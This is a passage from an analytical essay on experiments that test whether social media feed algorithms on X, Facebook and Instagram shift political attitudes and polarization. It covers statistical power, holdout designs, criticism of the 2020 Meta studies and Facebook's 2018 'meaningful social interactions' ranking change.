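Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did both in one experiment. In 2023, X let users choose between its algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 76% had used the algorithmic feed, X's default, before the experiment, and 24% had used the chronological one.

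Among the 1,206 people who had used the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched to the algorithmic feed with those who kept the chronological one. Among the 3,759 who had used the algorithmic feed, they compared those who switched it off with those who kept it. About 85% of participants said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

| Outcome (positive political figures mean more conservative views) | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
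|---|---|---|
| Index of all attitudes on policies and current news | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD |
| Engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in this table, but switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. Of the people who switched to the algorithm, 25% called the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Similarly, 41% of those who switched had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed.

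The experiment found no significant effect on affective polarization or partisanship, whether the algorithm was switched on or off. The researchers combined the two into one measure, and their estimate was precise. Judging by its p-value, switching the algorithm on changed this measure by between −0.04 and +0.03 standard deviations.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, feelings towards the opposing party changed after researchers moved hostile posts up or down on X for only seven days. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about parties may be too rigid to change over short periods, but given this result, that can't be the whole explanation. A switch between X's two feeds is less targeted than that reranking and changes many things at once.

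The opinion shifts came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats were largely unaffected, but the sample was too small to test differences between these groups reliably. If the pattern is real, the algorithm moved the two parties' supporters further apart on some issues (issue polarization) without making them like each other less (affective polarization).

Seven weeks is long for a company test but short compared with the years many people spend on X. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid says it is unknown whether the effect strengthens or weakens over time.

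### Why switching it off may have changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues looked for an explanation in the accounts people followed. Compared with a chronological feed, X's algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organizations and 27% more from political activists. It also showed 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. Among the 2,387 participants whose accounts the researchers could examine, 11.7% of those who had switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The difference was mostly in follows of conservative activists, and the two groups did not differ significantly in following liberal accounts.

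Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed, so users who leave the algorithmic feed keep seeing posts from activists the algorithm introduced them to. At the end of the experiment, the researchers checked the chronological feeds of a small group of participants who ran a browser extension. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had been moved to the algorithm than for people who had never left the chronological feed.

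The evidence that the algorithm changes whom people follow is fairly strong, because the researchers assigned feeds at random. Following an activist could plausibly then lead people to hold more conservative opinions, but the researchers did not test that step separately.

A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't establish that the two effects differ, since the second may just be a weaker version of the first. If the effects were equal and opposite, switching the algorithm off would have moved the overall attitude index by −0.124 SD, and the two effects would add up to zero. They add up to 0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.095 (a rough calculation from the published p-values), so chance is an unlikely explanation for the asymmetry in opinions. For engagement, the sum is 0.140 − 0.055 = 0.085 SD, with a margin of about 0.13, so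 those effects could well be equal and opposite.

The asymmetry could still come from differences between the two groups of users rather than from the direction of the switch. Gauthier and colleagues randomized which feed each person got but not which feed they had started on. People who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and college-educated (63%, compared with 56%), and more likely to use X for hard news. When the researchers reweighted each group to resemble the other on such traits, the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, might affect both the choice of feed and the response to it.

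Since the algorithmic feed is X's default, people on the chronological feed had chosen to leave it, and many had probably used it before. If its effects were permanent, those people should already have been affected, and a second exposure should have had less effect. The algorithm may have changed since they left, given that Elon Musk had bought the company less than a year earlier. Or the earlier effect may have worn off, which would mean that these effects do reverse but take longer than seven weeks to do so.

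X could settle much of this by randomly assigning new accounts to the chronological feed for a year, the algorithmic feed for a year, or six months of the algorithm followed by six months without it. If people who lost the algorithm halfway ended up with opinions like those of people who had it all year, the effect would be persistent, and selection could not explain the result. Until someone runs such a test, persistence is a good explanation of the X results but not an established one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues go too far when they say the existing X experiment illustrates that effects on both opinions and polarization are very likely asymmetrical, because it detected no effect on affective polarization in either direction.

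### Judging a feature by taking it away

People often draw broader conclusions from tests that remove a feature than those tests support. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for some Facebook and Instagram users and detected no effect on their political attitudes. This result can help a legislator judge whether requiring chronological feeds would quickly reduce polarization, but it is much weaker evidence about whether years of algorithmic feeds had increased it.

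Researchers can still use removal tests to study past effects. Gauthier and colleagues note that when people left Facebook altogether in a 2018 experiment, political polarization fell, so at least some of Facebook's effect must have depended on continued use. Their explanation is that leaving the platform cuts people off from the accounts they follow, while changing the feed does not. Researchers could test this by switching off the algorithm for two groups and, in one group, also restoring each person's list of followed accounts to what it was before they used the algorithm. If opinions moved back only in the group with restored lists, the followed accounts would be the likely reason that switching off the algorithm has so little effect.

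A pre-launch test adds a feature, so it avoids the Duolingo problem, but the feature's effects can persist after the test ends (hysteresis). If a company tries a new version on 3% of its 200 million users and then drops it, six million people still follow the accounts it led them to follow. Some of them will be in the comparison group of the next test, where engineers will treat them as if they had never used the dropped version.

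### Holding users back for a year

A long holdout does not require removing changes, because the held-out users never get them. Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms start a new holdout group every year and freeze its version of the platform for at least twelve months. The only exceptions would be changes meant to prevent direct and immediate harm, such as suicidal thoughts. Platforms would compare the group with everyone else on retention, user surveys and measures of harm such as conflict, and publish the results.

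A holdout would catch many slow effects on individuals, as well as the combined effect of changes too small to detect individually. Suppose a platform launches 50 changes in a year and each adds 0.002 SD of hostility. A survey of 100,000 people in each group has a margin of error of about 0.009 SD, so no single test would reveal a problem. If the effects add up, the total is 0.10 SD, which a holdout could detect by surveying 2,000 people in each group. The holdout would not identify which of the 50 changes were responsible. But Meta runs hundreds of thousands of experiments a year and could not follow each one for twelve months, so a combined figure may be the best available.

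Twelve months may still be too short. If launches are spread evenly over the year, users will have had the average change for only six months when it ends. About 88% of the eventual effect would have appeared by then if its half-life is one month, but only about 28% if its half-life is one year. Platforms could keep each group frozen for a second or third year while starting new groups.

Holdouts of that length are feasible. According to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Twitter kept a random group that included nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed after it introduced its algorithm in 2016. Researchers used this group to show that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they studied. If Twitter had also surveyed both groups, it could have compared the attitudes of people randomly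 assigned to spend years with or without the algorithm.

Moehring and colleagues warn that if engineers stop retraining the prediction models for users held out on the old version, those users' feeds will deteriorate and the current version will look better than it is. They want independent auditors to check for this. But retraining the old version on data from all users would introduce symbiosis bias.

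A longer test also doesn't correct for the posts and people that both groups share. In the invented case with a full-launch effect of 0.06 SD, a year-long holdout would still measure 0.01 SD. Interference may get worse, because held-out users' friends and favourite commentators have more time to change over a year.

Some outcomes are properties of the whole network, so comparing individuals doesn't reveal them. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used a model to estimate what a chronological feed would do to an entire online debate. It found that the feed consistently reduced segregation, the separation between groups in the debate. It contrasted this with the X experiment, which found no effect on affective polarization. The two results are compatible, since people can interact more across political lines without liking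 each other any better. The reduction is a model's estimate, and checking it would require changing the feed for everyone in the debate.

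## Small effects, null results and whether there is anything to detect

A test that ran for years and kept its groups perfectly separate could still miss a change in attitudes if too few people answered the survey. In a small sample, "no significant effect" may mean that there was no effect or that it was too small to distinguish from chance. Since 2020, researchers have run several large experiments on feeds and political attitudes, and most have found an effect on affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations or less. They disagree about how to interpret an effect this small.

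### How many people a test needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test gives a statistically significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, and they call a result significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. When they compare two equal groups, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

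people, where d is the effect in SD. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because d is squared, an effect a third as large takes nine times as many people to detect.

| Effect | People per group, one survey | People per group, with a baseline survey (correlation 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 390 | 140 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 570 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 6,300 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 56,500 |

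The last column shows the value of asking people the same question before the test. Someone who rates the other party at 10 in August will probably rate it near 10 in November, whichever feed they get. Analysts can subtract this predictable part of each answer, which multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the earlier and later answers. At r = 0.8, the test needs 36% as many people.

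One of the Meta experiments shows how much this kind of information can help. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) surveyed participants twice before the treatment began, adjusted for what they knew about each person, and report a minimum detectable effect of 0.019 SD for affective polarization. By the simple formula, their sample of 23,377 people can reliably detect an effect of 0.037 SD, and detecting 0.019 SD would take nearly four times as many people.

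Platforms usually have far fewer survey answers than clicks, because software records every click but people have to agree to answer a question. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues recorded 84 million likes, shares and other engagement events, but only 3,739 people completed the last survey. The events are also less informative than their number suggests, because they came from 9,386 people, and more clicks from the same person don't add another person to the comparison.

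A large company could detect much smaller effects. If it gave a new version to 3% of 200 million users and 1% of those answered a survey, it would have 60,000 answers. With another 60,000 from a comparison group, it could detect an effect of 0.016 SD without a baseline. But if it surveys nobody, its test can't detect a change in how users feel about the other party, even if it can detect a rise in sessions of a few hundredths of a percent, as Instagram's did.

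Small surveys also usually miss small effects and exaggerate the ones they detect, because they are underpowered. With 1,000 people in each group, a real effect of 0.03 SD would reach significance only about 10% of the time. To be significant, the estimate would have to be at least 0.088 SD, about three times the true effect. Pilot studies have the same weakness, so a team that takes its expected effect from a small pilot may recruit far too few people for the main experiment.

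### Ten launches that each pass

Suppose a company separately tests ten changes, each of which adds 0.01 SD of hostility, with 17,400 people per group. That is enough to detect an effect of 0.03 SD, but each test has only about a 15% chance of detecting an effect of 0.01 SD. On average, eight or nine of the ten changes pass and together add about 0.085 SD. There is a 19% chance that all ten pass.

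Small effects build up steadily only if the changes push hostility in the same direction. If each change were equally likely to raise or lower hostility by 0.01 SD, the total after ten launches would typically be only about 0.03 SD in either direction. A company that selects changes for engagement could plausibly keep increasing hostility if hostile posts attract engagement, but the evidence that they do is mixed.

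A company that surveyed users in every test could detect the problem without a bigger sample by averaging the ten estimates. Averaging cuts the margin of error by a factor of about three, which would give the company an 84% chance of finding that its launches add hostility on average. Like a holdout, this method would not identify which launches add it.

### The Meta experiments of 2020

The largest body of evidence comes from a collaboration between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 US election. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. From 24 September to 23 December, the researchers changed the feeds of consenting users and surveyed them about politics.

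Nyhan and colleagues ranked everything from friends, Pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning lower in the feed. This cut those sources' share of what participants saw from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from sources on the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and sources with no clear leaning took up the rest of the freed space. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15% of views to 2.81%. Participants were more likely to engage with the like-minded content they still saw.

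None of this measurably changed their attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues examined eight main outcomes, including affective polarization, extremity of opinion and belief in false claims, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. None of the 272 subgroup effects they tested was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They say they can rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more, but that bound has to cover the least precise of the eight outcomes. For affective polarization, Cunningham (2023), an economist who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, puts the margin of error at only about 0.03 SD in each of three Meta experiments.

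*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the second experiment, which switched users to a chronological feed. It involved about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The switch greatly changed what people saw but did not significantly change polarization. The third experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. This reduced participants' knowledge of the news but had no significant effect on polarization, according to the project's co-chairs, quoted in Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023).

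A later paper from the same project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), covers 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Removing political adverts for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarization either.

The project also paid people to leave the platforms. Munger's *Seeing Like a Newsfeed* quotes a passage reporting that leaving Facebook lowered support for Donald Trump by 0.026 units on the study's voting measure. The result was significant on its own (p = 0.015), but correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised the figure to 0.076, above the researchers' limit of 0.05. Readers told only that there was "no significant effect" would not know how close the result came to that limit.

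#### What Facebook changed during the study

Meta changed Facebook's algorithm while the experiments were running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point to 63 temporary "break-glass" changes that Guess and colleagues had not reported. The changes were meant to limit false claims of voter fraud around the election. Using a separate set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%.

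This affects one of the main findings about content. Guess and colleagues reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. That is about 59 untrustworthy items for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and were in force throughout, the algorithmic feed would have had about 78 without them, and the usual algorithm's advantage would be 22%, not 41%. The size of the correction is uncertain because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, the periods did not match exactly, and most of the changes have no public dates.

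The chronological feed was compared with an unusually cautious algorithm, so the null result on polarization is weaker evidence about the algorithm Facebook runs in an ordinary month. This doesn't establish that the ordinary algorithm polarizes. In the like-minded experiment, both groups kept an algorithmic feed and the emergency changes presumably applied to both, so those changes are less likely to have distorted the comparison.

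Critics also question the surveys. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* argues that changing a feed has little effect on answers to broad questions about attitudes, but a larger effect on answers about specific experiences, such as whether someone recently saw something upsetting. Asking about experiences could help a team detect a difference sooner, but it would not measure polarization, because a user who reports fewer upsetting posts has not necessarily warmed to the other party.

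### Two experiments that moved feelings

The clearest effect on feelings comes from an experiment on X by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, described in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. A browser extension left their feeds unchanged for three days, then reordered them for seven. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts that expressed at least four.

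Two experiments ran in parallel, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529 people, it added flagged posts that matched the user's politics.

| | Flagged posts seen, compared with control | Warmth towards the other party (0–100) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer flagged posts | −91% | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
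| More flagged posts | +23% | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

The confidence interval in each experiment comes close to zero. If the true effect in the first experiment were 2.11 degrees, a repeat with the same number of participants would reach significance only about 56% of the time. But the two experiments used different people, and feelings moved in opposite directions, as predicted. The two results together would be quite unlikely if the posts had no effect (p is roughly 0.003, calculated from the published intervals), so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

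A 23% increase in flagged posts cooled people's feelings about as much as a 91% cut warmed them. The intervals are too wide to say that adding hostility has a stronger effect than removing it. Nyhan and colleagues similarly acknowledge that increasing like-minded content might do more harm than reducing it does good, but for ethical reasons they only tested a reduction.

Piccardi and colleagues liken the effects, shifts of two degrees in warmth, to about three years of change in American affective polarization. However, the participants had all agreed to use X daily in a browser, had at least some politics in their feeds, and answered the final survey the day after the experiment ended. Flagged posts made them angrier and sadder in the moment, but that effect had disappeared by the time of that survey, and no one knows how long the change in warmth lasted.

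The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was larger and longer. From September 2024 to February 2025, Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. They assigned 2,729 people to a control group and between 1,312 and 1,444 to each of five new rankings. They had decided in advance to pool the five groups and compare them with the control group.

On average, the new rankings lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The index combined thermometer ratings with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. The gap between thermometer ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees because people warmed to the other party and cooled towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.11 degrees found on X, but that figure measures only warmth towards the other party.

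Baseline surveys were essential because, even if all 9,386 people had answered the final survey, the simple formula gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.064 SD, more than twice what the researchers found. Pooling the five rankings also helped, because only the one that moved toxic posts down (0.042 SD) and the one that added news (0.044 SD) had a significant effect alone. The researchers could not tell whether the five rankings differed in their effects.

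Results for outcomes other than polarization were mixed. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side, well-being and knowledge of the news did not change significantly. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD), so a company that judged these rankings by user satisfaction might have rejected them.

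*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement, says the Meta studies probably found nothing because they tested different algorithms. That may be right, but the results may also be consistent with each other. In a test with a margin of error of 0.03 SD, an effect of 0.027 SD would more often than not come out as a null result. The announcement also calls the effects of an algorithmic change permanent and potentially compounding, which the data don't support. Six months is long enough for novelty to wear off, but the experiment did not follow people after their feeds returned to normal, and it offers no evidence that the effect was still growing.

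### The case that little is happening

The simplest explanation of these results is that ranking has little influence on how people feel about the other party. The Meta experiments tested much larger changes than a typical launch makes. They replaced an entire ranking system or cut the main source of people's content by a third, and left the change in place for three months during a bitter election. Affective polarization still moved by no more than a few hundredths of a standard deviation. Five rankings that researchers chose largely for their potential to reduce polarization lowered it by only 0.027 SD. Changing one weight in a formula for some other reason probably has a smaller effect.

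There are good reasons to expect small effects. Politics made up 6.9% of what the median American user saw on Facebook in 2020, and news 6.7%. People also hear about politics from television, friends and family. Neil Malhotra, one of the Meta project's researchers, said in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* that political attitudes are "very sticky", and that people who find a feed less engaging may just turn to cable news or other websites. The algorithm may not even favour a user's own side. Solomon Messing points out in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that Facebook's ranking showed people less political content from like-minded sources than a chronological feed did.

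On this view, a company that launches an algorithm after a clean test will seldom do political harm, so most clean results are correct. This has little to do with the tests, because an ordinary A/B test doesn't measure attitudes.

The argument is strongest for a few months' change to one person's feed, which it covers directly. Malhotra says the findings apply only to the algorithms of autumn 2020 and might differ over a longer period or outside an election. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference in response among people who had joined Facebook earlier, which would have been one sign of an accumulated effect, but they say they cannot rule out effects of using Facebook before the study. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that repeating the experiments to see whether the results still hold is impossible because Facebook and Instagram have already changed so much.

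### How a small effect could have a large total

Even a shift of 0.03 SD could make many more people highly hostile on Facebook, which had 231 million monthly users in the United States in late 2020. If hostility followed a bell curve and every user became 0.03 SD more hostile, the share more than two standard deviations above the old average would rise from 2.28% to 2.44%, an increase of nearly 390,000 people. Whether this matters depends on how they act on their hostility, which a feeling thermometer doesn't measure.

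Cunningham instead estimates that the total effect of social media is 10 or 20 times as large as the effect the experiments measured, and he gives six reasons. The experiments made a limited change (depth), to individuals and not to their friends and family (breadth), for a short time (duration), after Facebook had already cut back on partisan content (timing). The other two reasons, category and population, presumably concern the kinds of content and people that the experiments left out. He calls his adjustments for these factors rough.

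Depth alone can account for most of the multiplier. Cunningham describes the experiments as cutting an individual's exposure to political content by 15%. If the effect is proportional to exposure, removing all political content would have about 6.7 times the effect (1/0.15). The other five adjustments together would then need to multiply that by only 1.5 to reach 10, or by 3 to reach 20.

The 15% is a loose summary of three different experiments. In the like-minded experiment, political content barely fell, while content from like-minded sources fell by a third and uncivil content by about a tenth. The depth multiplier is therefore about 3 if like-minded sources cause the harm, and about 9 if incivility does. It is also a guess that harm falls in proportion to the content removed. The last hostile post removed from a feed could matter more or less than the first.

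Cunningham assumes that people had spent about 1.5 months on the altered feed when they answered the survey. The dates reported by Nyhan and colleagues suggest a somewhat longer exposure. They surveyed participants on 4–18 November, six to eight weeks after the start, and again on 9–23 December, after eleven to thirteen weeks. They averaged the answers of people who took both surveys. The 1.5 months fits the first survey, but the average exposure for someone who took both is about 2.2 months.

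The correction matters less than how fast such effects build up, which is unknown. If they rise quickly and then level off, with a half-life of one month, the duration multiplier would be 1.5 with Cunningham's exposure figure and 1.3 with the longer one. With a half-life of one year, it would be 12 or 8.6, respectively. If the effects grew in proportion to time, the longer exposure would lower his range from 10–20 to about 7–14.

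Cunningham compares the result with the growth in American affective polarization, about 1.1 SD over 40 years. Multiplying an individual effect of 0.03 SD by 10 or 20 gives 0.3 to 0.6 SD, or roughly a quarter to a half of that growth. He says the experiments are consistent with social media having caused all of it. Even with the larger multiplier, that would require an individual effect of at least 0.055 SD, which is near or above the largest effect consistent with the experiments. The comparison is also inexact because the 1.1 SD is measured relative to the spread of opinion in 1978, which may have changed since.

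The bigger problem is that 0.03 SD is the largest effect the experiments could easily have missed, not an effect they found. If the true effect is zero, multiplying it by twenty still gives zero, so Cunningham's calculation shows that the null results are compatible with a large total effect but provides no evidence that one exists. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did find an effect that could be multiplied, 0.027 SD, but its rankings added constructive posts and news as well as moving hostile posts down, so that figure does not measure the harm done by the ordinary algorithm.

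#### Why Cunningham doubts it anyway

Cunningham thinks social media probably does not account for most of the growth in American polarization. His reasons don't depend on the Meta experiments:

- Polarization had been rising for about 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. (His summary says that much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access, but the study he cites stops in 2012.)
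- Partisan argument reaches people in other ways. He guesses that social media provides about a quarter of Americans' exposure to political news, with cable television and talk radio each contributing a similar share of partisan material. One study he cites found that cable news could explain an increase in polarization as large as the one seen between 2000 and 2008.
- Other countries adopted the same platforms, and affective polarization rose in some of them and fell in others.

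These reasons are persuasive against the claim that social media is the main cause of polarization, but weaker against a claim that it contributed, say, a fifth of the growth since 2010. Social media could have added to a rise that began earlier, and a platform may do more damage in a country with two parties than in one with six.

Cunningham also disputes the finding that political polarization fell when people left Facebook in the 2018 experiment. The study's polarization index fell by 0.16 SD, but the index included a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Cunningham reports that dropping this question halves the effect and makes it non-significant, and that neither of the study's two measures of feelings towards the parties changed significantly. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that leaving Facebook reduces affective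 polarization.

### Whether trials on individuals can answer the question

Bak-Coleman and colleagues object to any attempt to estimate effects on society by scaling up effects on individuals, whatever the multiplier. Most people worry about what social media has done to a society in which nearly everyone uses it or hears from those who do. But a trial that changes some people's feeds shows how the change affects those people while the society stays the same.

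Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that researchers in the like-minded experiment could only reorder what other people had shared, and that most of those people still had the ordinary algorithm. The accounts that participants followed also reflected years of recommendations, and the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that such choices persist after the feed changes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore call these problems fundamental barriers to causal inference rather than limitations. They add that the academic collaborations on political effects randomized individuals, although platforms have long used cluster randomization to test their own products.

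This is a serious objection to using the Meta results as a verdict on social media, but a less convincing reason to expect a large hidden effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that such trials can overestimate an effect as well as underestimate it.

They also describe polarization as a collective outcome, which is only partly right for affective polarization. Each person has a thermometer gap, and a country's figure is the average of those gaps. The cause, however, may be collective, such as a change in how politicians write. Researchers can therefore study a collective cause by changing it for a whole group and then surveying each member.

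The main danger in the argument is that people could use it to dismiss every null result and accept every positive one, so that no evidence would change their minds. They can dismiss a null result by saying that interference and past use may have hidden the effect. When Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect, Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggested that the experiment's design may have suffered less from interference because it acted directly on the content. That may be true, but the experiment also targeted the most hostile posts, which would produce a larger effect with or without interference.

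### What would count against a collective effect

The most direct evidence would come from testing the same change in two trials, one assigning individuals and the other whole communities. If effects spread between people, the community trial should show a larger effect, just as the Facebook voting experiments did when researchers included effects on friends. If both trials showed similar effects, and the communities were self-contained enough for influence to circulate inside them, that would be strong evidence against the idea that trials on individuals miss most of the harm.

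Such a trial needs more people because members of a community resemble one another. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people surveyed in each community and ρ is the share of all variation in attitudes that lies between communities. With 100 people surveyed in each and ρ = 0.01, the factor is about 2. Suppose trials on individuals had established an effect of 0.03 SD, and the collective effect was thought to be at least double that. To distinguish 0.06 from 0.03 SD, researchers would need about 35,000 survey answers for each version, or some 350 communities. If ρ were 0.05, they would need about 1,000.

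Group trials are expensive but possible. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend them and cite one that used Reddit's separate communities and another that used municipalities. Facebook could run one with the system that Karrer and colleagues built for its product tests. The trial would have to last long enough for people to adapt, and its organizers would have to state beforehand how large an effect they expected. Otherwise, if a one-year trial found no effect, people could always call for a three-year trial.

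A community trial would still miss harm that spreads through national politicians and television, which reach every community at once. Researchers can test parts of that route separately, for example by giving some politicians and commentators more attention for hostile posts over many months. If those people became no more hostile than others, one of the main ways an algorithm could change a whole country would look doubtful. The study of congressional candidates provides the first evidence of this kind, though it covered topics rather than tone.

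For the country as a whole, the remaining evidence is observational, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that researchers should give such evidence more weight. Much of the current evidence points against a large effect. Cunningham's comparisons between countries, and between people who use the internet and people who don't, cover whole societies over decades, so short treatments and small test groups can't account for the results. Someone who believes the effect is large can reply that online hostility reaches people who are offline through television and the politicians they vote for. That reply is reasonable, but it implies that polarization among people who are offline should speed up after politicians and broadcasters in their country take to social media, and speed up less where they do so later. If researchers found no such pattern across a few dozen countries, the case for a large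 collective effect would be much weaker.

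## What companies choose to measure and what the law requires

Companies decide what their tests record, so a clean result can reflect that decision as well as the limits of the experiment. Suppose a new version of a recommender passes every test, and hostile posts then spread across the platform. The test may have been unable to detect the effect, for example because creators adapted only after the full launch. Alternatively, nobody may have measured hostility, or staff may have found the problem and managers kept the change. These cases look the same from outside the company but need different remedies. A better experiment might catch an effect the old one missed, but it would make no difference if managers already knew about the problem.

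Internal records could tell the cases apart, and could also show that the change was harmless.

| What happened | Records that would show it |
|---|---|
| The test could not detect the effect | A test plan that includes hostility or attitudes, but with too few users, too little time or a design that misses adaptation |
| Nobody measured it | A complete test plan and launch review with no such measure |
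| Staff found it and the change stayed | A memo or result reporting harm, dated before a decision to launch or keep the change |
| The change did no harm | A test able to detect the effect, including effects that spread between users, which found none |

A leaked memo can prove that staff knew about a problem, but outsiders seldom see complete records, so they can't conclude from the lack of a memo that nobody looked. One change can also fall under several of these cases over time, for example if nobody measures the harm before launch and staff discover it a year later.

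### Facebook's 2018 change

The best-documented example is Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. In January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that product managers' goal would change from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that interacting with people was better for well-being than passively watching videos, and he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

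*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, describes a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

The company measured success in points. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted for how closely the people were connected. If every reply counted as a significant comment, the calm post in the invented tax example would earn 400 points per 1,000 views, and the hostile post would earn 950.

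Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that autumn about the response to a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are "guilty of saying." The list had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. At 30 points each, before any multipliers, those comments would be worth as much as 480,000 likes. Peretti had a reason to complain because BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, but Facebook's own researchers were reaching similar conclusions.

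Much less is known about what Facebook tested before the launch. The company correctly predicted that time spent would fall and that publishers would suffer. But the test results that Hagey and Horwitz report date from August 2018, seven months after the announcement. By then the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Their account doesn't establish whether anyone measured hostility before January, so either a test missed the problem or nobody looked for it. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, said the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire, which would fit either explanation.

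More evidence is available from after the launch. One memo reported benefits, saying that posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and that users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. Data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the new algorithm weighted heavily.

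In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported what political parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

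An ordinary A/B test would probably have missed this shift, because a party writes the same posts for users of both versions. The complaints also concern tone, which the study of US congressional candidates did not examine. However, the complaints are the parties' own explanations of their behaviour, and it is easier for a party to blame an algorithm than to admit that it likes making attacks. Hagey and Horwitz also do not describe any comparison with parties that the change did not affect.

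They also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, measured by the risk-protection firm Constella Intelligence. That period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the new algorithm existed, so the figure is poor evidence of the algorithm's effect.

### Fixes that had to protect the metric

Facebook's integrity team, which works on content quality and trustworthiness, looked for ways to fix the algorithm. One data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. The team later focused on "downstream MSI", a term that raised a post's position if the algorithm predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, weakening this term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content,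 and Facebook made this change in spring 2020.

Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the fix to other subjects. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, wrote in an April 2020 memo that he was open to testing it, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

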